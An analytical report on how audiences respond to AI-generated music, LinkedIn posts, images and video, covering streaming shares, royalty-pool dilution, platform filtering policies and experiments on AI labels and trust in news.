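Apple Music is a better test of demand because Apple neither hides AI tracks nor ranks them lower, according to 凤凰网's *苹果 Apple Music 不想放过任何一首 AI 音乐* (2026), a Chinese news report. Apple Music's head, Oliver Schusser, said on a Billboard podcast in August 2026 that AI music got less than 0.5% of plays. Visible labels were not due until later in the year, so they can't explain the low figure. It is close to Deezer's share once fraudulent plays are excluded, which suggests that few people were seeking out AI music even where the platform didn't restrict it.

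An unknown musician who doesn't use AI would also struggle to get plays. Recommendation software relies on what people have already listened to, so new tracks start at a disadvantage whoever made them.

The comparison with uploads also exaggerates how badly AI tracks do, because uploads are all new, while streams include decades of older songs. If music that arrived since January 2025 gets a quarter of all streams, AI tracks with 2% of all streams would have 8% of the streams of new music, or about 1.2% after removing the fraud. Both shares are still far below AI tracks' share of uploads, but the gap is much smaller than in the headline figures.

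Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. This shows that AI music reaches many people, but the figure could be this high even if they listened to little of it. If each person had saved 500 tracks and AI tracks were scattered among them at random, an AI share of 0.17% would be enough to give 57% of people at least one.

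Some AI songs do find a large audience. *Celebrate Me*, generated with the music program Suno and released under the name IngaRose, reached number one on the American iTunes chart in April 2026. Simpson points out in *Daily deliveries keep increasing* that few people now buy music there, so it is unclear how many sales that took. Barmack (2026) reports in *Apple Music's Big AI Test* that platforms are betting that AI's share of listening may not stay small.

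### How a shared royalty pool works

Music services generally pay out a share of their revenue rather than a fixed price per stream. In the simplest version, a service sets aside part of its revenue each month and divides it by the number of streams. If the pool is $1 million and there are 100 million streams, each stream earns one cent.

Suppose AI tracks then get 2% of streams. If they replace 2 million plays of other music, the total stays at 100 million, each play still earns one cent, and the other musicians' income falls from $1 million to $980,000.

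Or people might play AI tracks in addition to everything they played before. AI tracks would reach 2% of the new total with about 2.04 million extra plays. Each play would then earn 0.98 cents, and the other musicians would again receive $980,000.

As a group, musicians lose the same amount whether AI music takes their listeners or fills time that was previously silent, unless the extra listening brings in more subscribers or advertising. But saturation does affect which musicians lose. If AI piano music replaces human piano music, pianists bear the loss, whereas extra listening reduces every musician's pay by the same 2%.

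Bot plays take up nobody's attention but can take money from the pool in the same way. If 85% of the AI streams are fraudulent and the service refuses to pay for them, out of every 100 streams it pays for 98 streams of other music and 0.3 of AI music, so AI tracks receive about 0.3% of the pool. Without fraud detection, they would receive 2%.

Spotify paid more than $11 billion to music rights holders in 2025, according to PPC Land. Of that, 0.3% is about $34 million and 2% is $220 million. Spotify's actual figures may be quite different because its mix of AI tracks and its rules differ from Deezer's.

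According to Tubefilter (2026), the tracking group SlopTracker claims that 49 uploaders of AI music have taken about $2.5 million from human musicians by drawing listeners away from them. That averages about $51,000 per uploader, so AI music can pay well for a few people. If all the money came from Spotify within a year, it would be only 0.02% of Spotify's payout for that year. When royalties come from a fixed pool, AI tracks lower other musicians' pay even if people play them in addition to human music, so the group wouldn't need to show that they replaced it.

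Wendel cites a much more alarming forecast from a study by CISAC, an international confederation of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy. It estimates that nearly 25% of creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028. Dilution of the shared royalty pool alone would cause a loss that large only if AI tracks took about a quarter of all paid streams, many times their present share.

### AI-written posts on LinkedIn

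AI detectors need a fair amount of text, so social media posts are often too short to test. LinkedIn is one of the few platforms with plenty of long posts. In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) studied almost a million public posts that 420,288 people published there from June 2025 to February 2026. They left out posts shorter than 50 words. The detector EditLens scored each post from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited it.

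The detector classified 23% of the posts as "AI-generated", its highest class. It also put 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT in that class, presumably all wrongly. If it wrongly flags recent posts at the same rate and misses no AI-generated ones, the true share is about 18%. If it misses some, the share is higher. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that more than 40% of long LinkedIn posts are AI-generated.

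Their sample falls somewhere between what people post and what people see. They started with a random sample from a commercial database, then added recent posts that the same authors had written, commented on or reacted to, which made posts that attract reactions more likely to be included. The median post had 66 reactions and five comments.

Wu and colleagues tested whether AI-written posts get more engagement (reactions and comments combined) by comparing each post with others by the same author. This removes fixed differences between authors, such as fame. An AI-writing score 0.1 higher was associated with 1.5% more engagement. The effect is modest, since a post scoring 0.6 would get only about 3% more engagement than one scoring 0.4.

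Ten features of the posts, such as length and hashtags, accounted for 92% of the difference. Length accounted for 60%, because AI-assisted posts were longer and longer posts got more engagement. Links accounted for another 34%, because posts with links got less engagement and AI-assisted posts had fewer of them. After adjustment for all ten features, the AI score made almost no difference to total engagement, although posts with high scores still got slightly more comments.

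More engagement doesn't necessarily mean that readers got more out of a post. AI-assisted posts more often asked readers to comment, and posts that did so had about 60% more comments but only 8% more reactions. Some posters promise to send something to anyone who comments with a particular word. A reader who types "TRUST" to get a document can add to the count without having enjoyed the post. The count also leaves out people who read a post without reacting or commenting.

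Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 authors who had at least four posts, splitting each author's posting period in half.

| Change from first to second half | AI score rose | AI score barely changed | AI score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of authors | 6,616 | 9,460 | 6,314 |
| Engagement per post | +5.6% | +1.9% | −6.4% |
| Comments per post | +7.9% | +1.2% | −10.7% |
| Number of posts | +10.7% | −5.7% | +4.5% |
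| Total words written | +22.8% | −6.8% | +2.7% |

The remaining authors' changes fell between the cutoffs for the middle group and the outer groups. Authors who turned to AI got more engagement per post and also posted more. Multiplying the two increases gives a rise of about 17% in total engagement. But the number of words they posted grew by 23%, so engagement per word fell by roughly 5%.

The figures can't establish that AI caused the gains. An author who starts trying to reach a larger audience may turn to AI and also choose better topics or post at better times. Authors whose scores fell also posted more often, so AI isn't the only factor associated with frequent posting. The median author in this part of the study had only seven posts, which makes the change in any one author's score rather noisy.

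### Why these gains do not measure total attention

Imagine ten LinkedIn authors who each get 100 reactions a week. Five start using AI and rise to 106 each, while the other five drop to 94. The total is still 1,000. Comparing the two groups correctly shows that the AI users gained, but all of their gain came from the other five.

If people also spent more time on LinkedIn and every post got 10% more reactions, the total would rise to 1,100, but the AI users would be ahead by the same proportion as before. Wu and colleagues adjusted their comparisons for the month and weekday, or for the calendar week. This was reasonable because older posts have had more time to collect reactions. But the adjustment also removes any rise or fall that affects all posts, which a study of saturation would need to measure.

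The raw weekly figures don't show whether crowding reduces engagement. Engagement per post was about 37% below average in the week of 9 February 2026, which also had the most posts in the data. Crowding could explain this, but data collection ended that month, so these posts had had little time to attract reactions. The number of posts may also have peaked then because Wu and colleagues collected each author's recent posts, not because people published more.

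The incentive for each author is clearer than the effect on readers. An author who gains a few per cent more reactions by using AI has a reason to use it even if the total number of reactions is fixed. Once every author uses it, the average author could be back at 100 reactions, while everyone has longer posts to read. Wu and colleagues also think AI may help individual authors while making the platform worse.

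AI-assisted posts on LinkedIn may also send fewer readers to people who publish elsewhere. Authors in the top fifth by AI score put links in 12% of their posts, compared with 33% for the bottom fifth. A link can send a reader to a newspaper or a blog, so posts with fewer links probably keep more attention on LinkedIn.

### Measuring AI video

The same comparison for video would need AI's share of uploads and its share of viewing. The random samples of YouTube could provide both, because researchers know each sampled video's view count and could check whether it was made with AI. The share of uploads would be more reliable, because the samples probably miss the biggest hits, and a few AI hits could greatly change the share of views.

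A random sample of what is on the platform also does not measure what the recommendation software shows people. To find out whether YouTube offers AI videos to new users more often than to others, researchers would need to record what both groups see.

In an app with only AI videos, AI makes up all of the supply and all of the use, so comparing the two shares is pointless. To learn whether AI video apps such as Meta's and OpenAI's add to total attention, researchers would need to know how long people keep using them after the novelty wears off, and what they would otherwise have done with that time. Many downloads in the first weeks could reflect curiosity.

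### How platforms filter AI works

In the economic models, audiences are worse off when weak works keep them from good ones. Platforms can prevent this at several stages, and music services have chosen to act at different ones.

| Service | Labels | Recommendations | Payment and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Tags albums that contain fully AI-generated tracks | Leaves out all such tracks | Pays nothing for fraudulent streams; deletes AI tracks that fraudsters use or that nobody has played for six months |
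| Spotify | Badges for AI "personas"; voluntary credits for AI use | Leaves out personas by default, and tracks it considers spam or slop | Removes tracks for serious or repeated violations of its rules |
| Apple Music | Compulsory tags from suppliers, with visible labels to follow | No special treatment | – |
| Tidal | Labels tracks that are almost completely AI-generated | – | Pays nothing for labelled tracks |

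Deezer announced its deletions in July 2026, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Deleting a track that nobody has played for six months takes almost nothing from listeners, but it would raise the average value per title because there would be fewer titles.

Deezer also plans to let users remove AI tracks from their search results. The service already leaves these tracks out of recommendations, so people who choose this option would rarely come across them.

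Spotify introduced a spam filter, stricter rules on impersonation and voluntary AI credits in September 2025 (Moderelli, *Spotify Targets AI "Slop" and Embraces AI Music in New Policy*, 2025). In October 2026 it said it had removed more than 75 million tracks and kept another 50 million out of recommendations (Paul, *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as 'AI-Generated Slop or Spam'*, 2026). EconoTimes notes in *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) that the 50 million tracks may still be on the service and that Spotify gave no period for the 75 million. Spam also includes duplicates and artificially short tracks, which people were making before generative AI.

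Spotify said that the tracks listeners skipped, ignored or rejected were consistently ones it had identified as slop or spam. But Spotify also uses listeners' behaviour to decide what counts as slop, so this overlap is partly a result of how it classifies tracks. Showing that listeners don't want slop would require skip rates for tracks that Spotify had classified without using listeners' behaviour.

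Spotify says its AI persona badge labels profiles whose public identity appears to be AI-generated and does not concern how the music was made, so a real person who uploads AI songs under their own name would not get the badge. Spotify also lets recommendations include these personas for listeners who follow them, so an AI act can keep an audience it found some other way.

Deezer's approach and Spotify's slop filter have different effects on the random long tail. Deezer leaves out every fully AI-generated track, including any that listeners would have loved. A filter based on listeners' reactions can let those through, but it has to show each track to some people first, and fraudsters can fake the reactions. Tens of thousands of new AI tracks arrive each day, so even short trials would take a lot of listening. Playing 90,000 tracks a day to 100 people each for 30 seconds would take 75,000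 hours of listening a day.

Refusing to pay for AI tracks works earlier, by discouraging people from uploading them for money. Someone who makes 10,000 tracks hoping to earn 50 cents from each has no reason to send them to Tidal if it correctly labels them as AI-generated and pays nothing. A hobbyist who wants friends to hear a song still has a reason to upload it. But uploaders can try to disguise AI tracks, and Spotify expects detection to become harder as generative AI improves.

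YouTube Music also introduced AI labels in 2026 (McNeal, 2026, *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*). Labels leave the decision to the audience, so their effect depends on whether people care who or what made a work, which experiments can test. LinkedIn has added a way for users to report AI slop, which depends on users noticing it.

Platforms don't necessarily want less AI content. According to Complete Music Update, Spotify thinks that the more content there is, the more people need a platform to bring them the right content. If that is correct, a larger supply of music can strengthen streaming services even while it lowers musicians' pay.

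## Experiments and surveys on how audiences respond

Researchers can test whether people care who made a work by giving different people the same work with different labels, so that any difference in their reactions comes from the label.

AI works could also change how people value other media. If they made people distrust or tire of media in general, they could lower its value without reducing the time people spend on human work. They might instead make people appreciate human work more, which could raise its value per hour even as people spent less time on it.

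### The same work with a different label

Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, ran six experiments with 2,965 people. Participants rated art lower when it was labelled as AI-made, even when they said they couldn't distinguish it from human art and even when they believed a person had collaborated with the AI. In one exercise, they valued AI-labelled art 62% less than human-labelled art, according to Columbia Business School.

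People who rate a work lower do not always give it less time or money. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI, then measured how much they would pay, and how much work they would do, to finish reading it. The AI label lowered people's ratings of the story but did not change how long they spent reading it or how much they would pay or work to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more than AI writing.

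Stuff (2025) reports that almost 40% of the participants said afterwards that they would have paid less if AI had written the story. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. They did not have to spend any money to say so, and Abel and Johnson's results suggest that many people who say this would not pay more in practice.

The experiment used one story, and 654 people are too few to rule out a small effect. Stories may also differ from paintings, since people buy a painting partly for its rarity and its maker's name but keep reading a story mostly to find out how it ends.

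### Favourites without a label

Most media carry no reliable label showing whether AI made them, so people have to guess. In late 2024 a blogger posted 50 pictures, 26 of them made with AI, and asked readers which a human had made. More than 11,000 people took part, and the median person was right 60% of the time. The two pictures that people most often named as their favourite were both AI-generated.

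In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of 9,152 people who had judged whether their own favourite picture was made by a human or by AI. These people judged their favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. The difference was similar for AI-made and human-made pictures.

Among people with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, compared with 60% of those with the most positive opinion. Random choice would have given 52%, so even the strongest critics avoided AI pictures only slightly. In every opinion group, between a third and two fifths of people chose an AI picture as their favourite and thought a human had made it.

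People may enjoy a picture more because they believe a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person did. These data cannot separate the two explanations. Chen and colleagues found the same link in an earlier experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who had written them. They rated the AI poems higher than the human ones.

The AI pictures came from people who make AI art, so they were probably far better than the average AI image. Readers of one blog may also not be typical. Still, the test shows that good AI work can give people as much pleasure as human work when they don't know its origin. Part of that pleasure may depend on the false belief that a human made the picture, in which case labeling it as AI would lower its value to the same person.

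### AI labels on TikTok and other platforms

*Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared how people responded to TikTok posts before and after the platform began requiring creators to disclose realistic AI-generated content. A 2026 summary of the research by Science Says, *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, gives a sample of 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. Posts with a disclosure received 7–8% fewer likes.

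In eight accompanying experiments, Carney and colleagues found that the drop came from viewers feeling less connected to the creator, partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. Doubts about quality and a general dislike of AI did not explain it. According to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, the loss of connection disappeared when the disclosure named Photoshop's neural filters, a tool that sounded demanding to use.

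The stated reason for using AI can also affect how people respond. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study of AI-generated news images in which people responded better if the publisher said it was protecting someone's privacy than if it said it was saving money. Either way, they trusted the publisher less than if it had used a photograph.

Labels have had much larger effects in some online experiments than on TikTok. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes two experiments at Copenhagen Business School in which almost 700 people saw identical posts labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. The table shows the drop in emotional engagement compared with the human label.

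| Type of post | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset | 24 points | 46 points |
| Factual, such as a product description | 13 points | 27 points |

The two sets of figures can't be compared directly because one measures emotional engagement and the other measures likes. People in an experiment also look closely at a few posts, while people scrolling through a feed can miss a small label. Michael Wessel, one of the researchers, says many platforms deliberately make their labels hard to notice. He cites Meta's figure that about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels, though people can read a label without tapping it.

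In another experiment, with 911 people in 2025, labels helped participants recognise AI content but did not significantly change how likely they were to like, comment on or share it, according to Sherlock Communications. The evidence from TikTok suggests that AI posts get slightly less engagement when people know that AI made them. Likes don't measure viewing time, though, since someone can watch a whole video without liking it. AI-written posts on LinkedIn got slightly more engagement than other posts by the same people, perhaps because many readers did not know that AI had helped.

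### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

If AI makes it harder to know what is real, people might give up on news or turn to sources they trust. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. They registered the experiment, as *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (2025), at least a day before it began.

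The newspaper randomly gave 17,199 people one of two quizzes, each with three pairs of pictures. One quiz asked which pictures AI had generated, and the other asked which countries the pictures showed. People got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz and 88% in the other.

The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. It lowered trust in news by 0.1 standard deviations, and trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* also fell. Yet daily visits to the paper's website and app rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards. After five months, subscriber retention was 1.1 percentage points higher, meaning about a third fewer subscribers had left.

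Some of these changes were small, according to slides that Campante and colleagues presented in July 2026. Average trust in the newspaper fell by only about 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 3. The fall for each outlet was closer to 0.05 standard deviations. The 0.1 figure is for an index that combines newspapers, broadcasters and social media platforms.

The extra visits also faded, from 0.085 a day per reader in the first five days to 0.033 in days 16 to 20, which is too few to distinguish from no effect. Over the 20 days they added up to about one extra visit per reader. About three quarters of the increase came from the quarter of readers who already visited most, and the lightest readers showed no increase.

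The effect on subscriptions grew over the five months. Researchers could follow about 6,000 subscribers, half in each group, so the difference of 1.1 percentage points amounts to only about 35 people. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Campante and colleagues estimate that the higher retention is worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper. When asked, people who had taken the AI quiz were not willing to pay more for news than the others.

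A February 2026 survey of a different sample of 1,683 people found that the quiz had no effect on concern about misinformation or on trust. This suggests that a single quiz does not change attitudes for long, although the change of sample makes the comparison uncertain.

### Why a newspaper can gain when trust falls

In Campante and colleagues' model, readers want accurate information, but each outlet's reports contain some error, with variance σ. AI fakes raise this variance by Δ for an ordinary outlet. A trustworthy outlet can check what it publishes, so fakes raise its variance by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1.

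Suppose a newspaper starts with a variance of 1 and a website with 3. If Δ is 4 and α is 0.25, the newspaper's variance rises to 2 and the website's to 7. Both are now less reliable, so people are right to trust both less. But the newspaper's advantage has grown from 2 to 5, and more people choose it.

Campante told Nieman Lab that trustworthiness should become very valuable if it becomes really scarce (article excerpted in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*). In the model, this scarcity helps trusted newspapers but leaves their readers less well informed than before. The higher retention therefore helps the paper's income but is little evidence of whether people get more value from news as a whole.

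The readers of one trusted newspaper are also not representative of all media audiences. About 94% of the people who took the quizzes already subscribed, and about half were aged 60 or over. Those who took the ordinary quiz gave the paper 2.91 out of 3 for trust, compared with 0.26 for TikTok. The experiment did not measure visits to less trusted outlets, which lose readers in the model, or whether the extra visits to the paper replaced time with other newspapers. Accuracy matters less for songs and novels, so their makers may not benefit from distrust in the same way.

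A larger trial, publicly registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), could show whether the effect on retention holds up. The newspaper planned to include about 100,000 subscribers and later raised the number to about 150,000, split into three groups. One received an article and quiz about spotting AI videos, another received a link to a different story, and the third received no email. The trial ended in October 2025, but neither the registry nor the July 2026 slides include results.

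The group that got a different story will show how much of any effect comes just from hearing from the newspaper. But the effect could be hard to detect if few people opened the article. If one in ten did, and it raised their retention by 1.1 points, retention in the whole group would rise by only 0.11 points.

### When AI work makes other work seem better or worse

The newspaper quiz lowered trust in all news, but labels can make unlabelled pictures seem more real. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, six with real photographs and six with AI images. For some participants, three of the AI images carried a label. Participants then said whether they thought the events in each picture had happened.

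The labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in the unlabelled ones by about a fifth as much. Some of the unlabelled images were also AI-generated, so a platform that labels only part of its AI content can make the rest more convincing.

Horton and colleagues found a similar benefit for human art. People judged human-labelled pictures more creative when they compared them with AI-labelled ones. According to Columbia Business School, they did not rate the same pictures any higher when AI was not mentioned. The gain therefore came from the contrast with AI art.

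Learning about AI can also make people more suspicious of online news in general. Dobber reports an experiment in which 897 Canadians watched videos explaining how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation or art. Viewers became more likely to call online news false, but no better at telling true stories from false ones.

| Study | What people saw | Effect on other work |
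|---|---|---|
| Horton and colleagues | Human-labelled art beside AI-labelled art | Human art seemed more creative |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | AI images, some with labels | Unlabelled images seemed slightly more real |
| Dobber | Videos about what AI can make | People called more news false |
| Campante and colleagues | AI images they mostly failed to identify | Trust in news fell slightly, but visits to a trusted paper rose |

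These results conflict less than they seem to. In the label studies, people could see which works came from AI, so they doubted only those works. In the other two studies, people learned that fakes were common or hard to spot but couldn't tell which items were fake, so they doubted all of them. This resembles the start of Akerlof's market for lemons, where buyers who can't judge quality offer less for every car. The newspaper's higher retention shows that a good reputation can prevent the next stage, in which good sellers leave.

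In the newspaper experiment, people's willingness to pay for news did not change after they saw AI images. The art study measured perceived creativity and value, while the other two measured belief, and a person can believe a photograph more without wanting to look at it for longer.

In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI images affect demand for news. They showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI image, and measured demand for the outlet's newsletter. Average demand changed little, and many people could not remember where the picture had come from. Demand rose among those who failed to notice the AI image and fell among those who recognised it. This split is weaker evidence than the average result, because people who notice AI images may differ from others in ways that also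 affect their interest in a newsletter.

### AI writing aids in group discussions

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested how AI in a conversation affects the way people treat one another. They put 680 Americans into groups of five on a website resembling Reddit. Each group had three ten-minute discussions, about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four aids: a chatbot, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation.

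All four aids made comments longer. Comments averaged 28.6 words with the chatbot and 18.8 without AI, an increase of 52%. The conversation starters made participation more equal and comments more likely to get a reply. People who used the chatbot or the suggested replies said such tools would make them more likely to join online discussions.

Groups with the chatbot or the conversation starters rated one another's comments as less informative and lower in quality than groups without AI did. None of the four aids improved these ratings, and all of them led to more "dislike" reactions. With suggested replies, however, people also gave more "love" reactions and rated the replies they received slightly higher.

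Møller and colleagues also report that the aids made later conversation worse, even among people who did not use them. Suspicion that others were using AI may be part of the reason. People in groups without AI thought that about 14% of the other members were using it, compared with 38–44% in groups with AI aids. Yet only 13–16% of comments in the chatbot groups overlapped directly with the chatbot's text, since many people used it to check facts or find ideas.

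Half an hour of paid discussion among strangers is a poor guide to what people would do over months. Each version of the website was also tested on only about 27 groups, and members of a group influence one another, so the experiment provides less independent evidence than 680 people acting separately would. Every discussion lasted ten minutes, so readers could not choose how long to stay, and the experiment cannot show whether AI aids change total attention. It does show that people can write more while their readers get less from it, even when no AI account takes part.

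### What people say about AI music and what they play

Surveys suggest that many people dislike the idea of AI music. *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, describes a study by the entertainment research company Luminate in which net interest in music made with AI fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% in November. A negative figure means that more people felt uncomfortable with such music than comfortable. People were especially negative about new songs that imitate an existing artist.

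About a third of respondents were indifferent. The decline came from people who switched from a positive to a negative view, according to Audrey Schomer, who wrote the report. Each switch lowers the positive share and raises the negative one, so the difference between them can fall seven points when only 3.5% of people change their minds. Luminate did not ask why people switched, but Schomer suggests that musicians' campaigns and worries about jobs may have contributed.

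Listeners can avoid AI music only if they know what they are hearing. In a 2025 test by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, 97% of about 9,000 people could not tell fully AI-generated songs from human ones. Chen and colleagues cite a survey of 3,002 people in three countries in which most participants were guessing whether images, sound recordings and texts came from people or machines. People seem to be aware of this difficulty. In a Pew Research Center survey cited by Sherlock Communications, 76% of American adults said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell AI from human content, but only 12% felt very or extremely confident that they could.

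AI songs get a small share of plays on Deezer and Apple Music. Listeners' negative attitudes toward AI might be one reason, but new songs by unknown musicians also get few plays. If listeners usually can't tell AI music from human music by ear, dislike of AI can explain the low share only when they learn a song's origin some other way, such as from a label or an artist's profile.

Average attitudes are also weak evidence of whether AI music can find an audience. The AI acts Xania Monet and Breaking Rust have both reached the Billboard charts, although their makers are open about using AI. Telisha Jones, a Mississippi poet, created Monet and uses the music generator Suno to turn her own words into songs. She needs enough listeners who like the songs, but her royalties don't depend on whether most other people say they would rather not hear them.
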